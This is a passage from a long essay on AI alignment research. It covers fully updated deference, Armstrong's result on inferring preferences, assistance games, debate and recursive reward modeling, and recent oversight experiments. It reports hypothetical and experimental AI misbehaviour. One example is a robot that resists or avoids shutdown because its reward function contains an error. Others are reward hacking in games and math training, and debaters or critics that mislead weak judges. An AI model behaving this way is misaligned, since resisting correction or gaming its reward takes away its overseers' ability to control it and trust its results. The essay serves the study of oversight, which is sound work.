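The 2016 paper had already listed this option as a limitation. Researchers at MIRI developed it into a full objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Once the robot has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a machine that is wrongly convinced that people want paperclips and is unsure only about the color. It asks for their favorite color, learns that it is red,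 kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

Russell replied to Alexander that critics were underrating the step from writing down human values to writing down a method for learning them. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write a procedure that finds it and prove that the procedure works. He also said that a machine starting from a weak prior, one that rules out very little, would let people switch it off. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning method was progress toward a machine with the right values. But he said that if the method is wrong, the machine will learn the wrong values and be no easier to stop.

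I think Yudkowsky has the better of this as far as the off switch is concerned.

If the true reward function is among those the robot considers possible, its refusal to shut down does little harm. If it isn't, people need the switch, and the robot's uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to leave the switch alone. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which a programmer's sign error leads a robot to value an outcome at +54 when it is really worth −50. The robot ignores the order to shut down because it has never considered that its reward function might contain such a mistake. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the shutdown command solved the problem in Carey's simplest game, but not in one where the robot could avoid situations in which people could give the command. Some later designs protect the switch separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible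 Agents* (2025), for example, includes an explicit test of whether the switch still works.

### Armstrong's impossibility result

Russell's proposal also depends on machines working out what people want from what they do. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had helped prove that behavior alone is not enough. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said it was "mathematically completely impossible" to infer both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality by watching them.

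The proof is in Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behavior. An observer sees only the result, *p*(*R*). Now define a reversed planner, −*p*, which does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite. It follows that

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

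Someone who pursues their goals sensibly therefore behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and gets everything backward. Further observation can't separate them, because they act alike in every situation. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help either, since the reversed version takes about as long to describe as the original. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, for example that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. An observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which cannot come from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

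When Perry raised this in October, Russell accepted that the reversed explanation was logically possible. The chess champion Garry Kasparov might have wanted to lose every game, planned so badly that he kept winning, and then failed just as badly at looking unhappy about it. But Russell thought this made the word "preference" meaningless. If a player resigned every time they could checkmate in one move, it would make no sense to say they wanted to win. He proposed assuming minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. Researchers can start from such cases and work toward harder ones. Lee Sedol's losing moves against the Go program AlphaGo, for example, showed that he couldn't calculate the winning ones, not that he wanted to lose.

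Russell called the disagreement a matter of emphasis, and he was right as far as the theorem goes. Minimal rationality is a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong said was needed. Behavior can't establish it, because the reversed Kasparov also takes the checkmate. Armstrong and Mindermann had observed that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions of this sort. Russell based his confidence on much the same fact, that people routinely infer each other's preferences reasonably well.

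They differed more over how much an easy assumption could accomplish. A smoker who wants to quit faces a simple choice with every cigarette, but often lights it anyway. Russell listed weakness of will among the ways people depart from rationality, but assuming minimal rationality is not enough to identify which choices result from weakness. Armstrong wanted to look at people's internal models, the small pictures of the world in which they label outcomes good or bad. Someone planning a trip to the movies might imagine going with a friend and going alone, and prefer going with the friend. Armstrong called this a partial preference, and hoped to combine a person's many partial preferences into one utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are.

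He thought the worst difficulty was that people have no preferences about many situations they have never considered. If an elected leader starts to behave like an autocrat, voters may be unsure whether this is tyranny, which they should resist, or ordinary politics, which they should tolerate until the next election. Their choices in obvious cases will not settle the question. Armstrong later moved to a company called Aligned AI to work on concept extrapolation, which he discussed in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) has since questioned a premise that he and Russell shared, arguing that alignment should not treat preferences as the basic material.

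### Tool AI

Perry asked whether people could avoid the problem by building only "tool AI", systems for specific purposes. Russell did not think that would be any safer. Yann LeCun developed convolutional neural networks while working on a very narrow task, reading checks, and the technique went on to largely solve object recognition. Russell also argued that tools are agents. A Go program perceives the board and chooses moves, and a robot that cleans the house and looks after the dog has to perceive and act in a much larger world.

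The check-reading story is good evidence that narrow research can produce general methods, but weaker evidence against narrow products, since the check reader itself was never dangerous. Someone who favors bounded systems, as Drexler did, could accept Russell's history and still want companies to limit what each system does.

### Misuse, dependence and autonomy

Russell said that even if his proposal let researchers build machines that provably stay under control, someone could build one without the safeguards. He compared this to malware, which he said the world was "totally failing to control". He was not reassured by the idea that good machines would stop the bad ones.

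He also worried about enfeeblement, in which people hand the running of civilization to machines and forget how it works. He estimated that about a hundred billion people have lived and that each spent around ten years learning, for a total of a trillion person-years of effort to pass knowledge on. Once machines can hold the knowledge, much of the incentive to learn disappears. Few people would go through college, medical school and residency to do a job that a machine does better. Russell thought enfeeblement would be practically impossible to reverse, and that preventing it would take a cultural change he did not yet know how to bring about.

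Russell did not expect people to solve these problems by giving up on AI. He estimated that raising everyone to a comfortable Western standard of living would require a tenfold increase in world output, which he thought general-purpose AI could deliver by removing the cost of human labor. He thought people had so much to gain that only bigger catastrophes would make them stop.

Regulation seemed more realistic to Russell. Carmakers have to meet safety rules, while software companies disclaim responsibility in their license agreements. He wanted to start with rules nearly everyone would accept, such as a ban on AI systems that pose as humans. California already had a narrow version of this ban, mainly about elections. He also suggested that AI systems should pass safety checks before anyone puts them on the internet, though he did not yet know what the checks should be.

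Perry suggested that such rules would be temporary, and that it might become unethical to leave humans in charge once machines knew what people wanted. Russell disagreed, because people also want to make their own decisions. He said a government of machines might reduce crime and improve health, but there would be "a dramatic loss in autonomy". Parents eventually tell children to tie their own shoelaces for a similar reason, and he hoped machines would recognize that reason too.

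Perry thought autonomy was probably valuable only as a means, because people need it to pursue everything else they care about. If so, people would lose nothing by giving it up if machines became very good at providing everything else. Perry said that how people rank autonomy among their preferences was an empirical question. Russell's answer was also partly empirical, since he defended autonomy as part of what people want, not as something good regardless of what they want. The practical difficulty for his proposal is that people who value their independence still let others tie their shoelaces when they are in a hurry. A machine that learns from their everyday choices could infer that they don't value independence much. Russell feared that people would lose their autonomy so gradually that nobody would notice, and he wanted philosophers to help prevent this.

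### Assistance games since 2019

For years, researchers tested assistance games only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, tested one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person knows what the house should look like. Each correct block earns both players a point, and each wrong one loses them both a point.

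A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the likely rewards, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan.

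The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training set.

| | Share of house completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Standard method | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero also reduced the number of actions that real participants needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It learned from corrections without special training to do so. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the person removed a single block, it took down the rest of the extra row.

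This is good evidence against the view that assistance games are too hard to compute at any useful scale, but it provides much less evidence about Shah's caveat. The researchers told the assistant that the reward depended on matching some target house, so the true reward was always among the possibilities it considered. Nobody has an equally complete list of what people might want from AI systems in general. The theory is also unfinished. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) reports that finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general, and its proposed methods are for a narrower class called communication games.

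Russell still holds this position. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots. In that method, people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they rate highly, which can reward the model for fooling them. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the person actually wants, so the model gains nothing by creating a false impression. The researchers hope to train language models this way, which would require a model of how real users behave and a workable way to represent what those users might want.

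## Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike on judging work that people cannot check alone

Human feedback can train a machine only if people can tell good work from bad. Someone who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one, but few people could judge the design of a computer chip. If they guess, training will favor designs that look good to them. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, both wanted AI systems to help people judge other AI systems.

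### How a debate works

Irving explained his debate proposal in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true thing, and that system wins while the other loses. People could not judge every debate that training requires, so another model learns to predict their verdicts.

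*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a vacation. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. The judge likes Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater looks for the one objection that will win instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, so the debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. If Alice gives up on Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

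The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving gave the example of a debate about what quantum computers can do, before a judge who doesn't know the field. If a debater lies about a definition, they lose as soon as the opponent points to Wikipedia. If they falsely claim that quantum computers can solve some class of problems, they have to produce a method, and the opponent can question the details until the dispute is about a piece of algebra the judge can check.

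Debaters could also point out the judge's own mistakes. In one well-known experiment, researchers sent employers pairs of resumes that were identical except for the names, and those with white-sounding names got more callbacks. In Christiano's iterated amplification, the person choosing the subquestions may never think to ask whether the name mattered, but in a debate the opponent can raise it. Irving thought this made debate easier on people.

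### What a weak judge can settle

Irving and his coauthors supported the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation, in which the judge is a computer program with limited time. On its own, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If someone gives it a solution to check, it can settle the larger class of problems called NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. If two perfect debaters argue in front of it, it can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a limited amount of memory, even if the calculation took an extremely long time.

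Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can save a judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below about a trillion and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about forty rounds, a single number is left. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime, instead of testing about a trillion numbers.

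The theorem assumes perfect debaters as well as a reliable judge. Irving gave the example of a debater who says there are no black swans. If exactly one exists and the opponent is too weak to find it, the debater wins with a false claim.

The 2018 paper also reported a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that had learned to recognize digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge.

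| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, if the liar could change digits | After debate, if the liar had to pick a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one answer. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. The honest debater couldn't point to the empty space where an 8 would have a line. The test also favored debate, since a debater couldn't lie about a pixel and the judge had no opinions to overcome.

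### Irving's doubts about human judges

Human judges do have opinions, and Irving called human flaws the most important reason to be concerned. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving also worried about circularity. Debate relies on judging being easier than debating, but if a model needed human-level ability to predict people's verdicts, developers would have to align that model before using it to align the debaters. He considered this problem unresolved.

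Irving had already seen an honest debater struggle for a more ordinary reason. In an informal debate about quantum computing, he argued for the truth, but the judge had misunderstood the question at the start and nobody noticed. Letting judges speak up more would help catch such misunderstandings, but it would also tell the debaters more about the judge's biases, which a liar could exploit. Irving still wanted experiments to give debaters plenty of information, because a method that is safe only when it hides things from the machine may not stay safe with a very capable one.

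Irving wanted social scientists to help test debate. Language models could not yet hold a real debate, but people could play both debaters and the judge. Two experts who agree on an answer could toss a coin to decide which of them has to lie, and researchers could then see how often the liar wins. Nobody on Irving's project had experience running experiments on people, and he was writing a paper with Amanda Askell on the need for social scientists. On questions where people disagree too much, he wanted a debater to be able to win by showing that nobody knows the answer yet. He admitted that this relies on a very strong assumption, that humanity can put off such questions.

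The experiments with people soon revealed a serious flaw. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to study debates about physics problems. Barnes's team found and fixed several ways for liars to win, then got stuck on one, in which the liar gave a long, complicated argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Neither debater knew where the mistake was, so the honest one could only say that something seemed wrong, and the liar could answer that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Researchers now call these obfuscated arguments, and they are a counterexample to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

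### Learning a goal from feedback

In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike began with two machines that did something no person would have done. OpenAI had trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there collecting them, never finishing the race. DeepMind's AlphaGo, playing Lee Sedol, made Move 37, which no human expert would have chosen and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. People want machines to find solutions like Move 37, which served the real goal of winning, but not ones like the boat's, which earned points without achieving the real goal of completing the course.

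Leike's approach was reward modeling, in which one model learns from human feedback to score behavior and a second system learns by reinforcement to get high scores. The person giving feedback has to recognize a good result but doesn't have to know how to achieve it.

The second system may also find mistakes in the scoring. In the Atari game *Hero*, a player gets points for shooting spiders. Leike described a system that stood next to a spider, began to shoot and then turned away, so the shot missed. The reward model scored this as a hit. Because the spider survived, the system could do this again indefinitely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) shows that if people stop giving feedback, the score from the reward model can keep rising while the real game score collapses.

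The remedy was for people to keep watching during training and correct the reward model when it went wrong. This works for *Hero* because anyone can see that the spider is still alive, but a person can't tell at a glance that a chip will overheat.

### A tree of helpers

Leike's answer was recursive reward modeling, in which helper systems assist the human evaluator and learn their own jobs through reward modeling too. He told Perry how it might work for a system that designs chips:

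1. A person lists what matters about a chip, such as its speed and how hot it gets.
2. For each item, the person plans a helper that will study the design and report on that item alone.
3. If a report on heat would itself be too hard to judge, the person divides that job among further helpers.
4. Training starts at the bottom of the tree, with jobs that people can judge directly, and works upward.
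5. At the top, the person combines the reports into a verdict on the chip. A single model learns to predict such verdicts, much as in Christiano's distillation step.

Each helper should have an easier task than the system it helps to judge. But the list in the first step has to be complete. Leike and colleagues warned that if it leaves something out, the main system might do anything in that respect. A chip could score well on speed and heat but be impossible to manufacture. Leike expected human experts to write the lists at first, for trees perhaps three to five levels deep. Much later, AI systems might propose lists for people to evaluate.

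He set two tests for the scheme. Reward modeling has to work well in a single step, and errors must not build up as the tree grows. If five helpers are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five will be right only about 77% of the time. If each relies on five more equally good helpers, all thirty will be right about 21% of the time.

Not every mistake would spoil the final verdict, and Leike and colleagues hoped that training could dampen errors, for example by using several helpers for one job. If three independent helpers vote on each of the five items, all five majority verdicts are right about 96% of the time. But three copies of one model are not independent and will often make the same mistake. A system rewarded for finding such mistakes will also run into them more often than it would by chance.

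In 2019 recursive reward modeling was only an idea. A good experiment needed a task that was too hard for people to judge but easy enough for AI systems of the time, and few tasks met both conditions. Leike considered chess, with a helper that colors the threatened squares so that a beginner can recognize checkmate, but thought researchers could learn most of what it would teach them in simpler ways.

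Leike also conceded that the method has some limits in principle. Correct rewards can still teach a system the wrong goal, as in Shah's coin game, and he said there was a lot of uncertainty about how this might happen. The method is also poorly suited to moral philosophy. People can judge whether a book on ethics is new or interesting, but they may have to change their own values in the right direction to judge whether it makes moral progress, and Leike did not know how anyone would check that.

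### Agents or answers

Leike saw this scheme as related to debate and the work at Ought, but he said OpenAI and Ought concentrated on systems that answer questions. He wanted to train agents, which take a series of actions, because he thought people would build them anyway. His benchmark for generality was whether an agent could do most of what a person can do on a computer with a mouse and keyboard.

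Irving had said in March that anyone can turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. But he preferred to use advanced AI for slow, deliberate work, where people could spend a minute examining an answer. The two positions are compatible in theory, but a debate about every keystroke would be slow and expensive, so companies would be tempted to skip it.

Leike also said that reward modeling could produce better-than-human performance, while imitation and inverse reinforcement learning could not. He was right that plain imitation aims only to match the person, but his claim about inverse reinforcement learning seems too strong. Russell thought a machine could tell that Lee Sedol wanted to win. If so, it could pursue that goal with better moves than his, though it would still face Armstrong's problem of telling goals from mistakes. With reward modeling,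 people can say which result they prefer, although their judgments can be mistaken too.

Leike hoped to see, within five years, an agent that would learn how its surroundings work, learn a reward model from people and search for good plans. Researchers could then test whether it interfered with its off switch or tampered with its rewards. He also predicted that reward modeling would become much more popular. It did, but mainly through language models, which companies trained with human feedback to follow instructions and hold conversations. They later built agents on those models. Leike was right that people would want agents, but the most successful ones developed from the question-answering systems he had contrasted with his own work.

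Irving saw the limits of feedback first-hand after moving to DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that his colleagues had trained a language model called Sparrow mostly to answer factual questions, and that it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

### Debate on trial

By 2026 language models could serve as both debaters and judges, and researchers could test debate as a training method. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), including Shah, trained a model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the model had no opponent, it learned to fool the judge much as the Atari agent had, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played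 a critic that earned reward by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the real answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on, which matters more than the two-point gain because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the critic could also cheat. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors.

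A critic helps only if it can point out something the judge would miss. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds after the first critique made no measurable difference, though Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped when the judge was especially weak. The debates in both studies were much shorter than the long exchanges that give debate its power in theory, and Irving says that debates between current models break down after a few turns.

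*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a study with 507 participants, includes an experiment in which debate made human judges more accurate. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above chance. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, reaching 65.3%. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that several judges might be better than one.

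These judges were overseeing systems only somewhat beyond them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds as the gap widens, using Elo ratings like those in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would expect to score about 91%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate. In three other games, which included finding hidden flaws in code and unmasking a deceptive player, it succeeded between 9% and 14% of the time. Success rates fell further for stronger systems.

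### Experiments, papers and proofs

Leike would probably have approved of these studies. His doctoral work was on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run, and he came to think he had got lost in details that didn't apply to real machines. By 2019 he wanted safety researchers to work inside the projects building advanced AI, try things and learn from the results. He complained that the field produced "a lot of vague blog posts", which are hard to criticize or build on. Readers can point to a wrong step in a technical paper, and mainstream researchers are more likely to read one.

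Leike also wanted safety benchmarks. ImageNet, a large set of labeled pictures, had driven progress in computer vision because anyone could download it and measure an improvement. A good safety benchmark would let people build careers on making AI safer, and might eventually become an industry norm. He warned that such tests are hard to design well. Like a reward function, a benchmark encourages people to improve whatever it happens to measure.

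Blog posts have their uses, since Shah, Drexler and Wei Dai argued about AI services partly in the comments under one. The more serious objection to Leike is that experiments are informative if today's systems resemble the ones people worry about, but nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligent system. Irving now argues that theory can describe such a system in advance and show where a training method would break.

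The history of obfuscated arguments is evidence for both of them, because experiments with people revealed the problem and theorists then looked for rules that would avoid it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues propose a debate in which Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims and Bob only has to say how probable each one is. Alice must then pick one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a mistake that neither of them can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has.

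The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some good arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs a hundred independent steps, all of them true. If Bob rates each step at 99%, the whole argument comes out only 37% likely to be right. Alice can be sure of winning only with arguments that still hold after small changes in the probabilities, and some true conclusions may have no such argument that she can find. The first version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, which left an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, which is the sort of progress Leike hoped technical papers would bring.

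Irving did this work at the UK AI Security Institute, which he agreed to join in December 2023, according to his essay *Reflections on AISI*. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit he cofounded to work on alignment theory alongside experiments. In Resolution's launch announcement, the founders give nearly the opposite of Leike's advice about where to work. They say that safety research inside the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that if Resolution finds only obstacles, it can be louder about them from outside. They also acknowledge that all their bets could fail, which is more or less what Yudkowsky expects. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky told Irving at a conference in August 2026 that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

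Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021 and helped lead its team on aligning superintelligent systems. He resigned in May 2024, saying that OpenAI had come to prioritize products over safety, and joined Anthropic to continue working on scalable oversight.
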